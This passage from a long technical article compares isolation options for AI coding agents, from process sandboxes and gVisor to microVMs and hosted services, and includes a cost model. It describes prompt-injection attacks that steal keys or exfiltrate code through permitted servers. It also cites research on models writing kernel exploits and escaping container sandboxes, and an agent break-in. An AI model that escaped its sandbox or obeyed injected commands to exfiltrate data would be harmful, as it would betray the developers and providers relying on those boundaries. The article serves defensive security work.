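| Model error, such as deleting the home folder | Loses the home folder | Loses the project at most | Loses the project at most | Loses the project at most |
| Injected command that sends an SSH key to an attacker's server | Steals the key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Malicious package without a kernel exploit | Can use everything in the account | Can damage only the project | Can damage only the project | Can damage only the project |
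| Package with a known kernel exploit | Can take over the machine | Can take over the machine, unless the filter blocks a call it needs | Normally fails, because gVisor answers the call | Takes over the guest |
| Unknown flaw | One host-kernel bug is enough | One host-kernel bug is enough, if the sandbox can reach it | Normally needs a bug in gVisor and another in the host kernel | Needs a bug in the monitor, the hypervisor or host code that handles the guest's data |

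The three sandboxes do equally well in the first three rows. A developer with no sandbox gains a lot from adopting any of them, and the choice among them matters only if the attacker has a kernel exploit. The remaining harm is also the same, since a malicious package in any of the three can alter a build script that the developer later runs on the host.

NVIDIA's security guidance has similar priorities. It requires restricting network connections, blocking writes outside the workspace, and protecting the agent's configuration files, but only recommends a separate kernel. It also only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, which seems too lenient given NVIDIA's own tests. The red team got secrets out even where network rules were in force, because the agent repeated the secrets in its chat replies. The only reliable way to prevent this was to keep secrets where the agent couldn't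 read them.

### Theft through a permitted connection

The chat replies in those tests are one example of a wider problem that none of the boundaries solves. Suppose a developer adds GitHub to the permitted servers so that the agent can publish its work, and the project folder contains a file of passwords. An injected command posts that file to a repository the attacker owns. The process sandbox allows this because a permitted program is reading a permitted file and connecting to a permitted server. gVisor and the microVM's guest kernel allow it for the same reason, and any firewall outside them that checks only the destination also lets it through, so the attack succeeds in all four columns of the table.

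Wang and Zheng acknowledge this limit, calling a list of permitted addresses and ports necessary but insufficient because one address can serve both a legitimate service and something the attacker controls. Sandlock can also restrict web requests by type and path, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the sandboxed programs trust a certificate that lets Sandlock's proxy read what they send. Somebody also has to write rules that distinguish the developer's repository from the attacker's.

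Their other remedy is to split a task into stages with different rights. One stage could read a stranger's bug report without network access, and another could use the network without seeing the report. An instruction hidden in the report would reach only a stage that cannot send anything out. Wang and Zheng caution that the first stage can still influence the second through the data it passes on, and that a single step of real work often needs private data, outside text and the network at once.

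A developer can apply both remedies as easily in a virtual machine as in a process sandbox, because neither depends on which kernel handles the system calls. This kind of theft is therefore no reason to prefer one boundary over the other.

### The case for a second kernel

Wang and Zheng exclude attacks on the kernel by hostile code, but NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel because of this threat. Agents run arbitrary code by design, so hostile code can attack a shared kernel directly. NVIDIA considers gVisor better than sharing the kernel but possibly weaker than full virtualization. According to shayon.dev, removing some system calls reduces the attack surface but doesn't change the boundary.

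Wang and Zheng's assumption was safer when an attacker had to develop an exploit after a bug became public. In 2026 several exploits were public before users' distributions had released fixes, and an attacker could use them immediately without knowing much about kernels.

AI models are also getting better at turning published bugs into exploits. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the description of a known kernel bug and the patch that fixed it, which is roughly what anybody can see once a fix is public. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced the required component of an exploit in 14 of 25 Linux tasks, and in 23 when it also had an existing demonstration of the bug. These components are not enough for a complete takeover, and several weaker models solved none of the tasks without such a demonstration. But Opus 4.6 dates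 from February 2026, and newer models are probably better at this.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task in its SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container set-ups with deliberately added, known weaknesses. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Prasakis cites, suggests that the skilled attacker may sometimes be the agent itself.

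Process sandboxes have relied on few people being able to write kernel exploits, and these results also weaken that defence. They are weaker evidence that a virtual machine is safe, because Marchand and colleagues did not test hypervisor escapes and researchers have used AI tools to find hypervisor bugs too. Still, Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the minimum for strong isolation, with a container inside it.

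Attackers can easily include a public exploit in any malicious package, but at present they may have little reason to. Most of the agent users in Prasakis's survey ran no sandbox, and on their machines a package can read the SSH key without an exploit. If strict process sandboxes became common, attackers would need a kernel exploit to get the same access. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 may therefore understate how useful a second kernel would be if everyone followed Wang and Zheng's advice.

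Another reply is that policy mistakes are easier to notice with a virtual machine. It starts by sharing nothing, so if the developer forgets to share a folder, the build fails. If a process sandbox's policy leaves out a restriction, everything still works and nobody notices. A careful process sandbox can have part of this advantage. Sandlock denies access to files unless a rule permits it, but it allows every system call that isn't on its blocklist, so a forgotten entry could expose a kernel bug. Virtual machine products don't always keep the advantage either, as Cowork's whole-disk share showed.

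*The Sandboxing Manifesto* takes the strongest position against process sandboxes. Its definition of a sandbox excludes anything that relies on the host kernel, including containers, seccomp and gVisor. That definition would also exclude a microVM on a Linux laptop, because KVM is part of the host kernel. The manifesto is also wrong that "no configuration can weaken" microVM isolation. arrakis weakened its own by turning on nested virtualization, which two of the KVM exploits published in 2026 required.

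The two mechanisms also work well together. The kernel developer Jarkko Sakkinen thinks that treating the agent as an adversary requires tighter security than usual, because a program can react fast enough to exploit any brief gap in the rules. He recommends starting with a simple process sandbox, mainly to protect the home folder, and wrapping it in another layer. He wrote one such sandbox, Landstrip, so he too has a product in the comparison.

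### When a virtual machine is worth its cost

The rough calculation below uses invented numbers to show where the two sides disagree. It assumes a developer who already has a process sandbox with a good policy and is considering a virtual machine with the same policy.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| How often hostile code runs in the agent's sandbox | 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years |
| Share of that code with a kernel exploit that gets past the process sandbox | 2% |
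| Days a year on which the laptop lacks the fix for such an exploit | 73, or 20% of the year |
| Cost of a compromised laptop | $50,000 |
| Cost of running the virtual machine | $100 a year, mostly in lost time |

Assume that the policy stops all hostile code without a kernel exploit, and that the virtual machine stops the rest. The second assumption is generous to the virtual machine, since hypervisors have bugs too. The virtual machine then prevents an expected yearly loss of

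0.1 × 0.02 × 0.20 × $50,000 = $20.

With no sandbox, the expected loss would be 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000 a year, if every piece of hostile code did its full damage. The policy removes $4,980 of that, and the hypervisor removes the remaining $20, which is less than the $100 it costs. On these numbers, Wang and Zheng are right that a laptop agent does not need a hypervisor.

Now change only the share of hostile code that carries a usable kernel exploit. The virtual machine breaks even when

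share = $100 ÷ (0.1 × 0.20 × $50,000) = 10%.

If half of all hostile code carried such an exploit, the virtual machine would save $500 a year and be well worth having. Wang and Zheng's threat model in effect sets this share to zero, while people who expect AI to make kernel exploits easy to produce think it will rise. Both sides are guessing at this share, the most important number in the argument, because neither the incidents nor NVIDIA's tests measure it.

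The other inputs can change the answer too. The calculation assumes that hostile packages arrive at random times, but an attacker could release one just after an exploit becomes public, when almost every laptop is vulnerable. The 20% would then be close to 100%, and the virtual machine would break even with the share still at 2%. A developer who can change a bank's production systems might face a loss of $1 million instead of $50,000, which raises the yearly saving from $20 to $400. If a developer installs fixes and restarts promptly enough to leave the laptop exposed for only a week each year, the saving falls to about $2.

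The cost of the virtual machine is the only input developers can measure themselves. If a developer already uses a virtual machine because the project needs its own Docker engine, the stronger boundary adds almost no cost, so even a saving of $20 a year justifies it. For anyone else whose time is worth $60 an hour, that saving covers 20 minutes of work a year. The developer who tested Docker Sandboxes for Docker's blog spent 30 minutes on a single mismatch in memory page sizes.

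## Running the agent elsewhere: Codex cloud, Claude Code on the web and Copilot

A developer who doesn't want to maintain a virtual machine can move the agent off the laptop. OpenAI and Anthropic offer cloud versions of Codex and Claude Code, and Microsoft's code-hosting company, GitHub, runs its own agent, Copilot. The developer describes a task, and the agent works on a copy of the project on somebody else's server.

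### One task on a hosted machine

Suppose a developer asks Codex cloud to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project. As OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains, Codex creates a container and copies the repository into it. It then runs a setup script that has full internet access and can install packages with `npm install`. By default, Codex then turns off the container's internet access and starts the agent, which edits the code and runs the tests until it has a result. The developer gets a list of the changed lines and can turn it into a pull request, a proposed change that people review before merging.

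The setup script can use the developer's stored secrets, such as a private package registry password, but Codex removes them before the agent starts, which protects well against injected commands. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问* gives the example of a bug report containing an instruction to send the project's latest commit to an outside server. With the default settings, the agent would have no internet connection to send the commit and no stored secrets to add to it.

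The same sequence protects much less against a malicious package, because its installation script can run while both the secrets and the internet are available. The package could also alter a tool that the agent uses later. Codex keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on business plans it shares that copy with everyone who uses the same environment, so one bad package could affect a colleague's task. This risk is inferred from the order of the steps, not from a reported attack. A developer can reduce it by storing only credentials with limited permissions, such as a registry token that can read packages but not publish them.

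Claude Code on the web and Copilot follow much the same steps but under different rules. Copilot can run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds, or in a newer, lighter "cloud sandbox". The table shows what the companies promise in their documentation.

| Service | Stated isolation | Network while the agent works | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | "Isolated OpenAI-managed containers" | Off by default | Secrets during setup only; ordinary environment variables throughout |
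| Claude Code on the web | A fresh virtual machine for each session | A list of permitted domains by default | A proxy outside the machine adds the GitHub token and other stored keys |
| Copilot on GitHub Actions | A fresh virtual machine, if GitHub hosts it | A list of permitted addresses by default | The agent gets secrets set for agents, but not those set for Actions |
| Copilot in a cloud sandbox | A temporary Linux environment, separate from other sessions | Same policy settings as the Actions version | The agent gets secrets set for agents |

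### What the descriptions leave open

OpenAI's phrase about containers could mean that customers' containers share a kernel or that each runs in its own virtual machine. On an unpatched host, an attacker could use a bug like Copy Fail to reach another customer's processes if they share a kernel, but not directly if each container has its own virtual machine. Anthropic promises a virtual machine but doesn't name the hypervisor or the virtual machine monitor.

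GitHub is more specific about its cloud sandboxes, which it builds on a Microsoft service. Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* describes the service as microVMs with their own kernels, suitable for running untrusted code from several customers. Microsoft, which sells the service, doesn't name the hypervisor there either. Customers can't inspect the host, so they have to take all these descriptions on trust.

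The network rules have gaps that matter more for everyday attacks. The default allowlist in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* includes every address under `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`. Anybody can rent storage from Amazon or Google, so an injected command could probably send the project to an attacker's account there. A developer can turn the network off, but Claude Code still has to contact Anthropic's service, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave that way.

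Copilot's firewall covers only commands that the agent starts through its shell tool. According to GitHub, it does not cover setup steps or the tool servers that a developer connects, and a sophisticated attack may get past it. GitHub also says the firewall works only in the Actions environment, so it is unclear how a cloud sandbox enforces the same policy.

### What the move removes

Code that escapes from a hosted sandbox reaches the hosting company's server, which doesn't hold the developer's SSH key, browser sessions or other projects. A mistaken `rm -rf` in the sandbox deletes only a temporary copy of the files. Malicious settings in a repository can also do much less damage. Claude Code's cloud version still runs the repository's hooks, but on a disposable machine instead of the developer's laptop.

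A local virtual machine that shares only the project folder keeps most of these things out of reach. A remote machine also protects them if the local boundary fails because of a hypervisor bug or a badly chosen share.

Claude Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, but its local boundary has not been repaired. According to The Hacker News, the new default addresses SharedRoot, except for users who still choose to work locally.

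There is no good evidence that Anthropic made the change for security. In October, Felix Rieseberg cited convenience and performance. Those are good reasons for a new default, but a narrower file share would have protected local users too.

### Tokens, review and custody

The agent still needs access to the repository, so an attacker who controls the agent could misuse that access. Anthropic keeps the real GitHub token outside the virtual machine. Its proxy accepts a limited credential from the machine, replaces it with the real token, and allows pushes only to the session's current branch. Code in the session therefore cannot copy the token, but it can still use whatever access the proxy allows.

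The documentation is less clear about how many repositories this covers. *Configure cloud environments* says that requests to GitHub's API reach only repositories attached to the session. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that a session can access any repository the connected GitHub account can see. The first statement may describe the proxy's limit on API requests, and the second may describe which repositories a user can attach. A cautious developer would assume the broader access and connect an account that can see few repositories.

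Copilot has tighter rules for returning its work. GitHub lets it push to only one branch, and a person has to review and merge its pull request. GitHub also scans the changes for security flaws, leaked secrets and known malicious packages. By default, it doesn't run automated workflows on the pull request until someone with write access approves them. This approval is useful because a workflow may have access to secrets that the agent can't read, and the agent may have changed the scripts that the workflow runs.

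GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments in an issue, before the agent reads the issue. This stops one simple form of prompt injection, but instructions in visible text or in a package's documentation can still reach the model.

A hosted service in effect gives the agent the separate clone described earlier, so altered Git hooks and untracked dependencies don't reach the developer's laptop. The pull request can still contain a harmful change to a build script, which will run on the laptop if the developer tests the branch there, even before merging it.

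Some changes can take effect without going through the laptop. Claude can watch a pull request and reply to reviewers from the developer's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that these replies may trigger automation that responds to comments, including tools that change live servers.

The provider also holds a copy of the source code. Using Copilot changes little for a project already on GitHub, because GitHub already has the code. Claude Code normally downloads the project from GitHub, but it can also upload a local repository, including the history of every branch. On macOS and Linux, the upload leaves out uncommitted changes to files that look like credentials, but on native Windows it includes uncommitted changes to any tracked file. On all three systems, it includes any password in the project's history. A local agent also sends code to its model provider, but usually only the parts it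 reads.

### Other customers on the same host

Running an agent in the cloud exposes it to possible attack by another customer on the same computer, the threat that led cloud providers to adopt microVMs. An attacker who escapes from a neighbouring sandbox might read the project's code or any secrets then in use. Keeping long-lived keys in a proxy and deleting the machine after the session both limit what the attacker can take.

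The customer cannot fix a bug in the host. iTnews explains that no change inside a guest could fix PwnEscape, for example. A provider with staff on call will often patch its hosts faster than a laptop's owner would, but some risk remains, as the PwnEscape leak on Vercel's servers shows.

A flaw in a shared service can also affect many products at once. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft runs two other services on the same base as Copilot's cloud sandboxes. This sharing makes the base a more valuable target than any one laptop. Whether a developer is safer there depends on how well the provider isolates and patches its hosts, which is hard to judge from the public descriptions.

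### Price, delay and fit

| Question | Sandbox on the laptop | Hosted service | Remote machine the developer manages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the machine | None beyond the laptop | No separate charge for Claude Code; about 13 cents an hour for a GitHub sandbox with 4 GiB of memory | Hardware or rent, plus maintenance |
| Delay before work starts | Short once the tools are installed | Copying the repository and installing packages, unless cached | Short once the tools are installed |
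| Laptop goes offline | The agent stops, unless its model is local | Running tasks continue | Running tasks continue |
| Private company network | Available if the rules allow it | Usually unavailable without special set-up | Available if the machine is on that network |
| Phone or circuit board on a USB cable | Possible, depending on the sandbox | No | Only if someone plugs it in there |
| Build that needs macOS | Yes in a process sandbox, not in a Linux guest | Not in Claude Code's or GitHub's Linux sandboxes | Yes, on a Mac |

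The machine costs little. GitHub calculates that ten minutes with 4 GiB of memory costs $0.0216. At that rate, five such tasks a day would cost about $24 over 220 working days, and a sandbox left running for eight hours a day would cost about $228. GitHub first deducts these charges from the computing allowance in the customer's plan, and it charges nothing extra for its local sandbox. Model use costs extra, and GitHub (2026) has billed it in credits on all Copilot plans since June. Anthropic counts cloud sessions toward the same usage limits as local ones, so running several tasks in parallel reaches those limits faster.

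Startup time depends mostly on the project. Claude Code saves the disk after the setup script runs and reuses it for about a week, so later sessions can skip this step, which is the slowest. A new session may therefore start with files that a malicious package left during setup. The provider also reclaims idle machines, and any commands still running are lost.

Hosted services suit self-contained tasks in GitHub repositories with good automated tests. They suit GitLab projects less well, because Claude Code can accept an uploaded copy of the repository but cannot push the result back to GitLab. They are also awkward for developers who want to try each change in an editor within seconds, or whose program needs the company's internal database. Claude Code's cloud machine has about 16 GB of memory and four virtual processors, which may be more than a laptop can spare but too little for a very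 large build.

### A remote machine of one's own

A team can use cloud sessions while running the commands on its own servers. Anthropic released a test version of this in August 2026 for organizations on its Team and Enterprise plans. *Claude Code Self-Hosted Environment Feature Arrives* (Kazue, 2026) describes a trial on a machine rented from Amazon. The sessions can reach internal databases, and the servers can run Linux or macOS, so Mac-only builds are possible. Copies of the repository stay on the team's servers, but Anthropic still receives the session's content.

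The team also becomes responsible for isolation. It has to supply its own Git credentials and cannot use Anthropic's store for network secrets. Anthropic tells administrators to assume that anyone who can send tasks to a server can run code on it. By default, that includes everyone in a connected Slack workspace, even people without a Claude account. Anthropic's software scans each repository for settings that would give a session access outside its own workspace, but by default it logs a warning and starts the session anyway. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* recommends having a dedicated team operate the system, which rules it out for many small companies.

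A developer working alone can more simply log in to a spare computer or a rented virtual machine and run the ordinary agent there. The machine should hold only the project and a credential for that one repository. The developer should leave SSH agent forwarding off, because hostile code on the machine could use the laptop's keys to log in to other servers. A rented virtual machine depends on the provider to patch the host and on the developer to patch the guest. A spare computer at home has no other customers on it, but hostile code there can try to attack the laptop and everything else on the home network unless the developer puts the spare computer on a separate network.
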